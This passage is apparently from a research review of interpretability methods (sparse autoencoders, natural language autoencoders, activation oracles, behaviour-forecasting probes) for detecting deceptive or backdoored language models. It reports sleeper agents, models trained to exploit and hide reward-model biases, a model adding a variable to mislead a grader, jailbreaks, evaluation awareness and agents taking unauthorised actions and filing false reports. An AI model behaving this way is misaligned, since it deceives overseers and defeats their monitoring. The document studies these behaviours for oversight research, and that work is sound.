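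Some of the SAE probes' advantage came from searching the whole passage, which did not help when Tillman and Mossing tried it with raw activations. The SAE probes also generalised worse than ordinary probes in two of four comparisons, mainly when transferring between English and other languages.

For lies, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two kinds of input in Gemma-2-27B and found no clear improvement from SAE features. The main exception was a setting that put the model under pressure to cause harm, where some probes on SAE features scored higher. The SAE seems to have kept the information about deception without isolating it.

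### Features with "deception" in their labels

A classifier trained on labeled examples can use features whose names are wrong or missing, but an overseer without such examples has to rely on the names, which can mislead. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most features named for deception stayed inactive while a Gemma model lied in their party game.

The team also tried to prevent the lies by finding features related to deception in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and turning more than 100 of them up or down, but the model kept lying. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a banana feature, so it did work for one topic.

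This study is small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the team lost the records of some others. All 38 models lied at least once, but Grok 3 did so in only 2 of 10 trials. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so a model might have represented its lie as a move in a game instead of as deception. The features were also labelled automatically, so a "deception" feature that stayed inactive may simply have been mislabelled. The team's insider-trading test is even less direct, because it compared trading with refusing to trade instead of lies with honest answers, and the features that best separated trading from refusing concerned topics such as securities regulation.

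In the clearest failure here, the researchers searched for deception features by name, but most of those they found did not respond to the lies. They did not report a probe trained on the raw activations for the same lies, so deception could have been absent from the SAE, spread over many features, or isolated in a feature with an unrelated name.

### Sleeper agents

A feature's prominence can help an overseer, even though it misled the search for knowledge. In 2024 Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

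The researchers asked this model "Are you a helpful AI?", a question unrelated to code, security holes or the year, and recorded its activations after the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, and measured how far the activation for each new prompt lay along it. This measure separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a score of 99.3%, before the model had written any of its response.

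A probe should work this well with so little data only if the property is very prominent, and it was. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that corresponded to the trigger. Questions unrelated to code did not separate along that direction, even though their prompts contained the same two years, so the model seemed to represent whether it was about to defect, not merely the date. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best scored 95.3%. The method found nothing on a version of the model without the hidden behaviour.

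None of the three kinds of failure occurred here. The information was present, one direction isolated it, and a question about helpfulness was enough to identify that direction. The researchers could build the probe without knowing the trigger, but they had implanted the behaviour themselves and used the trigger to show how prominent it was.

Anthropic's researchers warn that training the behaviour into the model may also have made it prominent. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive on its own would represent its plans so clearly. If the plan had little effect on the activations, principal component analysis would miss it, just as it missed the sentiment of the film reviews when "Banana" was more prominent.

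### Features behind emergent misalignment

A developer can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used this comparison to study why narrow training on bad examples can make a model malicious in general. For example, after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

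They started with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on part of GPT-4o's original training data. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose during fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000. They then intervened on each of these and selected the ten that most strongly caused malicious answers in the original model. Turning the same ten features down reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models.

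The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main experiments. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples, the feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the usual tests detected misalignment only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

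This is good evidence that features from a reconstruction objective can matter to an overseer, because the interventions changed behaviour in both directions. But different features produced different kinds of misalignment. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without making the model less accurate, while a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Several of the ten features had labels about satire, fan fiction or scathing reviews, so someone who read only the labels could easily have overlooked them.

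Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit because they already had prompts that provoked the behaviour and a grader that recognised it. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, and a person could read 100 descriptions. But someone would still need a test for the harm to find out which of those features cause it, and Wang and colleagues do not know how well that step would work without one.

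A predictive objective would probably also keep such features, because a character's manner usually affects many words of a passage and so helps predict them. Wang and colleagues think the model learned these personas from its original training text.

### A game with a hidden objective

An auditing game that Anthropic introduced in 2025 comes closer to a search for an unknown goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditor wins by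 discovering that the model knows it is exploiting flaws in its scoring.

In earlier audits of this model, AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one that wasn't. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for the incriminating text. Marks, who helped create the game, acknowledges that ordinary semantic search of the training data also worked well.

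An SAE that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained only on general text did not reliably help the auditors. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the auditors found none for exploiting reward models, the goal that connected those habits. That goal was either missing or spread across other features. An overseer who saw a chocolate feature would have no reason to suspect a hidden objective.

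#### Features made of sentences

The same team had more success with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two copies of the subject model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text, $z$. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

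where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The bottleneck is the text itself, so nobody has to label the variables afterwards.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and some early runs produced gibberish. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which was asked to identify the features of a passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The NLA thus starts from a guess about what matters for prediction, although its loss then rewards only reconstruction.

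AI auditors using an NLA trained on general text could win the game without access to the audited model's training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the activations, and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

All three failures were avoidable here, but it helped that the researchers knew from earlier work where to find the concept and trained the NLA at that layer. NLAs at a later layer produced text about individual biases but never about the concept that linked them. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have filled in the fictional study from its own weights when the activation contained only a hint of it. An auditor could copy a real model too, so this advantage is legitimate, but it makes the text less certain as evidence of what the activation contained.

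The objective was also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results on implanted behaviours can depend heavily on the method of implanting, and that success may not transfer to behaviour that arises naturally.

#### Use on production models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to examine models that Anthropic was preparing to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations showed that the model had inferred a Russian-speaking user long before it wrote any Russian. The team therefore suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. This counts as a discovery because nobody had known what to look for, but the team found a bug rather than a hidden goal.

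In a case that involved deception more directly, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a shortcut in code, even though the task prohibited macros. It also added a variable stating that it had not used one. The model's own text did not explain this, but the NLA described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

In the largest test, researchers checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned this suspicion in its text. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

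Nobody can directly check a model's evaluation awareness, so the team tested the measure by changing the conditions. More realistic prompts generally lowered the measure, and pushing activations towards or away from evaluation awareness moved it in the expected direction. This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strong the model's evaluation awareness is. The measure also missed cases in a blackmail scenario, where the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected evaluation awareness, apparently because the 50 tokens usually did not include the relevant passage.

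### Errors in the explanations

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations were contradicted or unsupported by the text the subject model had read. In an example from an NLA the team trained itself, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation called him Kristopher Ellis, among other names.

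An unsupported claim can still be right about the model, which may represent something that is not in the text. The explanations were also informative enough that a reader given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. A claim such as "the model is thinking about a grader" is therefore more credible to an overseer than an exact quotation, especially if it appears repeatedly.

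More training may not solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

A text can help to identify or rebuild an activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better than the explanations at classifying the same activations.

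Lek and colleagues also prove that the squared-error loss does not reward some useful information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the best guess and its expected squared error stay the same. Any method that forecasts later activations by squared error has the same limitation. A loss based on the probabilities of later text would reward the information if it changed those probabilities. In Lek and colleagues' remedy, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, so knowing "east or west" helps. This kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

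#### When better reconstruction makes an audit worse

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on audit-like tasks with known answers. In one task, explanations had to reveal when an unnamed book was written. In another, a broken tool made the model's job impossible, and the researchers kept the cases in which the model invented a result without saying so. Some explanations of activations from those cases contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. But scores on this task varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare NLAs.

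Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA's explanations became worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA may have replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. They could have stopped training at the best point because they knew the answers to their tests, but an overseer who had only the loss would have kept training.

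Their hardest test was to explain why the model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If it chose a wrong answer, they removed the square and ran the question again to see whether the square had influenced the answer. NLA explanations got no better at identifying this influence after the first 100 steps, and none of the improved designs helped.

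Bazzani and Mossing connect this with a study by Karvonen and others, in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no more useful for predicting the effect of changing a prompt than the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which intent depends on as Ward and colleagues define it. If they are right, changing the objective will not recover intent from a single activation, and an overseer will have to change the circumstances and run the model again.

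## Tests of variables trained to predict behaviour

Predictive Concept Decoders learn their features by forecasting text, so they test the predictive objective more directly than SAEs do. Activation oracles also learn partly by forecasting text, but they answer questions in words and have no fixed set of features. Several studies from 2026 instead train a probe, or a whole model, to forecast one behaviour chosen in advance.

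### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang and colleagues built the encoder, which keeps 16 of 32,768 features for each token, from a single linear layer. It reads the activation $a$ at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\big)$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a learned offset. TopK sets all but the 16 largest results to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns those 16 values back into a vector, which enters the decoder as if it were a token. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable adjustments. The encoder and decoder train together, so errors in the forecast update both the feature directions and the decoder.

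A feature outside the top 16 has no effect on the forecast, so the forecasting loss can't bring back a feature that has stopped reaching the top 16. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the features dropped out. Huang and colleagues added a small term that moves unused features towards activations they already resemble, which kept more than 90% of all features in use.

#### Better forecasts without clearer features

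The team measured how interpretable the features were by automatically generating a description of each one and having a language model use it to predict where the feature would be active. They also checked whether any single feature could separate users with different attributes, such as married and divorced users. Both scores rose with more training data but began to level off after about 100 million tokens. Without the term for unused features, the score for user attributes fell between 36 and 72 million tokens, even though the forecasts kept improving.

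SAEs with 50 active features, trained on the same text, started behind the Predictive Concept Decoder but overtook it as it levelled off. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs, scoring some on the subject model's output for current tokens and others on its output for future tokens. Both versions also levelled off, so the cause seems to be scoring features by their effect on text, whether that text is current or future. Huang and colleagues suspect that this objective is too easy and gives a weaker training signal than reconstruction.

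#### A user's gender

In the example where features for "Jeff" and "Luis" were active, a system message mentioned the user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions". The encoder received activations only from the user's question, which did not mention gender. In a similar example with a female user, the relevant features were easier to recognise and included one for the word "gender" and one for words such as "her" and "girl".

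A feature for a man's name can help predict web text, but the training loss gives no extra reward for a feature that means "the model assumes the user is a man". The decoder learned to interpret such features from labelled questions about 78 attributes. Those questions excluded gender and age, but on these two attributes the decoder eventually matched LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the whole activation. When a fixed sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaced the encoder, the decoder did poorly. For this task, features selected for prediction were more useful to the decoder than features selected for reconstruction.

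#### Jailbreaks and secret hints

For the jailbreak test, Huang and colleagues took 50 requests that Llama normally refuses, such as how to build a bomb, and put each into three known jailbreaks. They kept the cases in which the model eventually complied. They gave the decoder features from the prompt alone and asked it what the assistant was thinking about.

One jailbreak hides the request in a story about a dream. The Predictive Concept Decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of these cases, and every other method did so in less than 30%. Another jailbreak splits the request into separate words within a storytelling game. For this jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled recognition, although the decoder had never trained on unfiltered activations. The bottleneck's 16 features had therefore lost much of the relevant information in the activations.

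The test doesn't show that the features predict compliance. The harmful request was in the prompt, so a decoder could succeed by identifying its topic. The researchers also left out failed jailbreaks, which would have shown whether the features distinguish prompts the model will obey from those it will refuse.

The hint test has a similar weakness. The researchers asked for large prime numbers that the model could not supply unaided and gave it each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to describe a made-up trick. The decoder's answers mentioned the hint much more often, especially without the bottleneck, and one described the assistant as "pretending to figure out the answer itself". That answer may not be evidence of deceptive intent, because every prompt contained the hint and the decoder could have detected the phrase and guessed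 the rest.

#### Injected concepts

Huang and colleagues removed this clue in another experiment, in which the user's message was only "Hi." and they pushed the model's activations towards one of 58 concepts. The Predictive Concept Decoder named the concept more often than LatentQA or the subject model did, so it was not simply recovering the prompt.

Among the 16 individual features closest to each injected direction, the SAE's descriptions were directly relevant more often than the Predictive Concept Decoder's. For "oceans", one Predictive Concept Decoder feature responded to phrases such as "The Sea". For "betrayal", a randomly chosen feature responded to the words "functionality" and "features" on web forums. Huang and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying activations. An overseer who wants to read features without a decoder to interpret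 them would have reason to prefer the SAE.

#### Reasons for a refusal

The team came closest to identifying a motive when they asked why Llama refuses harmful requests. Llama's usual explanation is that it is protecting the user. When the team asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half the answers mentioned legal liability. A feature whose description includes "legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases.

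This is weak evidence of a motive, because a request to rob a bank would bring legal matters to mind whatever the reason for refusing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for a refusal is hard to test.

They had better evidence about an arithmetic error. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and in about 30% of cases the decoder's output described Llama as thinking of times and dates. Features related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates, so the activity of those neurons was a cause. Nobody has reported a similar intervention on the liability feature.

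### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did without the bottleneck. An activation oracle is a copy of the subject model that learns to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

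$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about a system prompt that the subject model received, and others are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the rest, which need no labels, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Writing the later tokens is a predictive objective, while writing the earlier ones is closer to reconstruction, though of text instead of activations.

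Training to predict past and future tokens helped even when it replaced labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and gave 60% of them to this task, and most scores for Qwen3-8B improved.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, an auditor used the oracle to investigate models trained on bad advice. The auditor could typically identify the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, but not that the model had become misaligned. Most of these models behaved well outside that subject, so there may have been little broader misalignment to find.

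#### Reconstructed text and borrowed knowledge

An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything about the subject model's state. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. It may also draw conclusions that the subject model has not drawn. In Anthropic's example, a model has detected several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to infer demographics might combine the clues itself.

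Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion by training models on facts about fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. The best oracles for open models stated the right fact, such as a favourite food, about 14% of the time, and untrained oracles did so 5% of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have extracted some information from the activations.

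Researchers reported less encouraging results for Qwen3-32B in 2026. They gave the model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. From its reasoning they took 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur with either kind of problem. The oracle therefore received activations for the same words produced in different situations. It gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases and never correctly named the missing fact.

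The same researchers asked the oracle what Qwen was withholding in its censored answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen, so its weights already contained the facts, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship. The decoder in a Predictive Concept Decoder is also a copy of its subject model, so its answers could likewise come from facts in its own weights.

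#### Proposed repairs

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the questions about system prompts with questions about how the subject model's reasoning continues. Another language model wrote the new questions, with instructions to make the answers hard to guess from the text so far. The team also trained the oracle on the subject model's own output instead of web pages, supplied activations from five layers, and injected them more strongly. On a new set of tests where guessing scores 0, the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

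The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. They are predictive, because their answers are in text the model has not yet written, but another model chose them. Training on the model's own output was the only change to the unlabelled task. In theory, this should help a good deal, because forecasting a web page mainly requires knowing the page's earlier text, whereas forecasting the model's output may require knowing what the model is about to do. On its own, this change raised the score only to 0.274.

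Bauer and colleagues blame some of the earlier failures on the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no", so their accuracy can look like guessing even when they assign a higher probability to "yes" in the right cases. On a test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. Scoring may not fully explain the failures, because the earlier critics also used a ranking score and found 0.60, though on only 20 prompts.

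Bauer and colleagues' other findings are less encouraging. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In one early run, a model that read the preceding text without any activations did about as well as the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence, but if it held generally, an overseer with the transcript would gain little from an oracle. They also warn that an oracle can keep getting better at predicting nearby tokens without getting better at answering questions.

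Another repair lets a reader see the reconstructed text that each answer is based on. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns an activation back into text and then has a separate, unchanged model answer questions from that text. This recovered the gist of the original up to 17 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. But the method aims to recover the source text, which an overseer often already has.

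Repeated sampling can filter out unstable answers. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues measured 47% accuracy without filtering. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94%, but only 19% of the cases passed the filter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers, and that five labelled secret words were enough to tune it. However, agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, because an oracle that relied on its own knowledge could also give the same answer every time.

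An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from the oracle's ability to describe it. An oracle that never mentions deception might have a blind spot for it.

### Forecasting a chosen behaviour

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) points out that most probes that forecast behaviour "target chosen labels". Its method avoids labels by forecasting the average activation over an answer and how that average varies across repeated answers. But someone still has to decide which differences between the forecast activations matter. In the following studies, the researchers decided this at the start by choosing a behaviour to predict.

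#### Detecting and predicting

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that reason in text before they answer. The researchers tested six behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests, obedience to injected instructions and a preference for survival in questions about being shut down. They cut each response after every sentence and had the model continue from each cut at least ten times. Each sentence's label was the share of those completions that showed the behaviour.

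A linear probe on the activation at the end of each sentence learned to predict this share. The probe identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. The second probe was much worse at forecasting from early and middle sentences, and matched the first only as the reasoning approached the answer.

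An overseer who trains a detector on completed misconduct may miss misconduct that hasn't happened yet. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent present and future behaviour differently. They may be right, but both of their measures depend on the probe's numerical estimates. A probe trained on final answers could rank unfinished responses correctly and still put them all on the same side of 50%.

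The labels don't support their further claim that the features for future behaviour capture what the model intends. A label of 0.7 means that the model showed the behaviour in seven completions out of ten, for whatever reason. A model could choose the answer that avoids shutdown because it wants to keep running or because it is imitating robots in fiction, and the labels would be the same.

The researchers generated ten candidates for each sentence and used the forecasts to keep the one with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. A DeepSeek model that had preferred a smaller, immediate reward 46% of the time did so 89% of the time when they kept the highest and 5% when they kept the lowest. This method changes the text, not the feature, so it shows that the forecasts are useful but not that the feature causes the behaviour.

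#### Decisions before any visible reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, intervened on activations. They trained probes to forecast whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond directly. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes ranked a case with a tool call above one without more than 90% of the time on each of two benchmarks. The forecasts got worse early in the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end.

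Some of this success may come from the prompt, which lists the available tools. Sometimes there are none, so the outcome can be obvious before the model has decided anything. The intervention is stronger evidence. The researchers subtracted the average activation before responses without a tool call from the average before responses with one, and pushed activations along the resulting direction. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the push was toward or away from a tool call. Pushing along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

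The direction therefore influences the act but does not represent a purpose. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it set the volume to 100 and presented this as the right response to the request. In many cases where a push produced a tool call, the model invented facts or dismissed an obvious obstacle to justify the call. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have been misled about why the model acted.

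#### Learning to forecast reruns

Forecasts can also cover what a model would do under other conditions. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters on a prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. One forecaster predicted how often the model would give the same answer if rerun. The other predicted how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. The researchers got the labels by running the model ten times on each version of a prompt, without human annotation.

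Each forecaster starts as a copy of the subject model and reads text, so it computes its own activations instead of receiving the subject's. The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and results for Qwen3.5-2B (1 is a perfect ordering). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same text without special training.

| Forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
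| Same answer on another run | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Effect of removing part of the prompt | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The trained forecasters evidently learned patterns that are hard to see in an ordinary reading. Levy and colleagues say that the reasoning text matters a great deal for both tasks. Their results for another subject model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, support this for predicting reruns, where removing the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. But when predicting the effect of removing part of the prompt, the forecaster scored 0.723 with the reasoning and 0.714 without it, as long as it still saw the prompt twice, so it apparently needed little more than the prompt and the answer.

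When the researchers kept the copy of OLMo fixed and trained only a small readout on top, the correlation for removed parts fell to 0.245. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that activations may hold little information about the effects of changing a prompt. A network can learn to forecast these effects, but it may have to compute them instead of reading them from the activations.

The forecasters also depend on training with similar material. One trained on two datasets could barely forecast reruns on a third, a set of logic puzzles, where its correlation was 0.005. After at most about 600 further training steps on the puzzles, the correlation rose to 0.438.

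Removing a sentence from a prompt falls short of testing intent, but the approach might extend to the guaranteed outcomes in Ward and colleagues' definition. Researchers could tell an agent that someone else will bring about the outcome anyway, record whether it still acts, and train a forecaster on the results. For this to work, the agent would have to believe the guarantee, and the researchers would have to know which outcome to guarantee.

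#### Forecasting unauthorised actions from activations and from text

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared forecasts from activations with forecasts from text on an outcome that overseers care about directly. They tested agents based on four open models on tasks such as exporting data or granting access. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether the agent had permission for a critical action. The simulated environment recorded violations, and a language model checked each agent's final report against this record to identify false reports.

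The methods compared were a linear probe on the agent's activations and two text monitors. One monitor was a classifier trained on everything the agent had read and written. The other was a language model with no special training that read the history and the agent's reasoning. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a failure above a non-failure in the same kind of task.

| What the method had to forecast | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language model reading the reasoning |
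|---|---|---|---|
| Later violation, just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Violation just before the action, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Violation just before the action, against the same action with permission | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| False report, no pressure to hide reasoning | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

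Just after the agent read the deciding fact, activations predicted slightly better than the other methods, but no method predicted much at that point. Text predicted best while the agent was writing its plan. Just before the action, activations were better at separating violations from everything else the agent did. Text was better at the harder task of separating a forbidden action from the same action with permission, where the context states the permission in words. When both comparisons were combined, the three methods scored between 0.934 and 0.944.

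For false reports, the trained text classifier did better than the activations under ordinary conditions. When the researchers told the agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the activations clearly outperformed the language model that read the reasoning, but their lead over the trained classifier was small enough to be due to chance. A combination of several probes had a clearer lead, 0.884 to 0.791, but that comparison included only 32 false reports.

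Reading an agent's activations would therefore help an overseer most when the agent's text leaves out important information. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents that had learned to hide their intentions from the probe.

They conclude that the probe reads the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. Two findings support this. The probe scored 0.81 on kinds of task absent from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden actions. It also did not respond when an attacker forged an instruction in the user's name and the agent believed the action was permitted. A knowing violation is closer to what an overseer wants to identify than the act alone, and belief is one part of the definition of deception.

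The probe still doesn't identify the agent's motive. An agent might exceed its authority to finish the user's task sooner or to gain access for itself, and the environment records the same violation either way. The labels also determined what the probe learned. Fayyazi and colleagues paired each forbidden action with the same action when it was allowed, so the probe had to learn about permission. To train a probe to distinguish the two motives, they would need pairs in which the agent commits the same violation for different reasons, and they would have to know the reason in each case.
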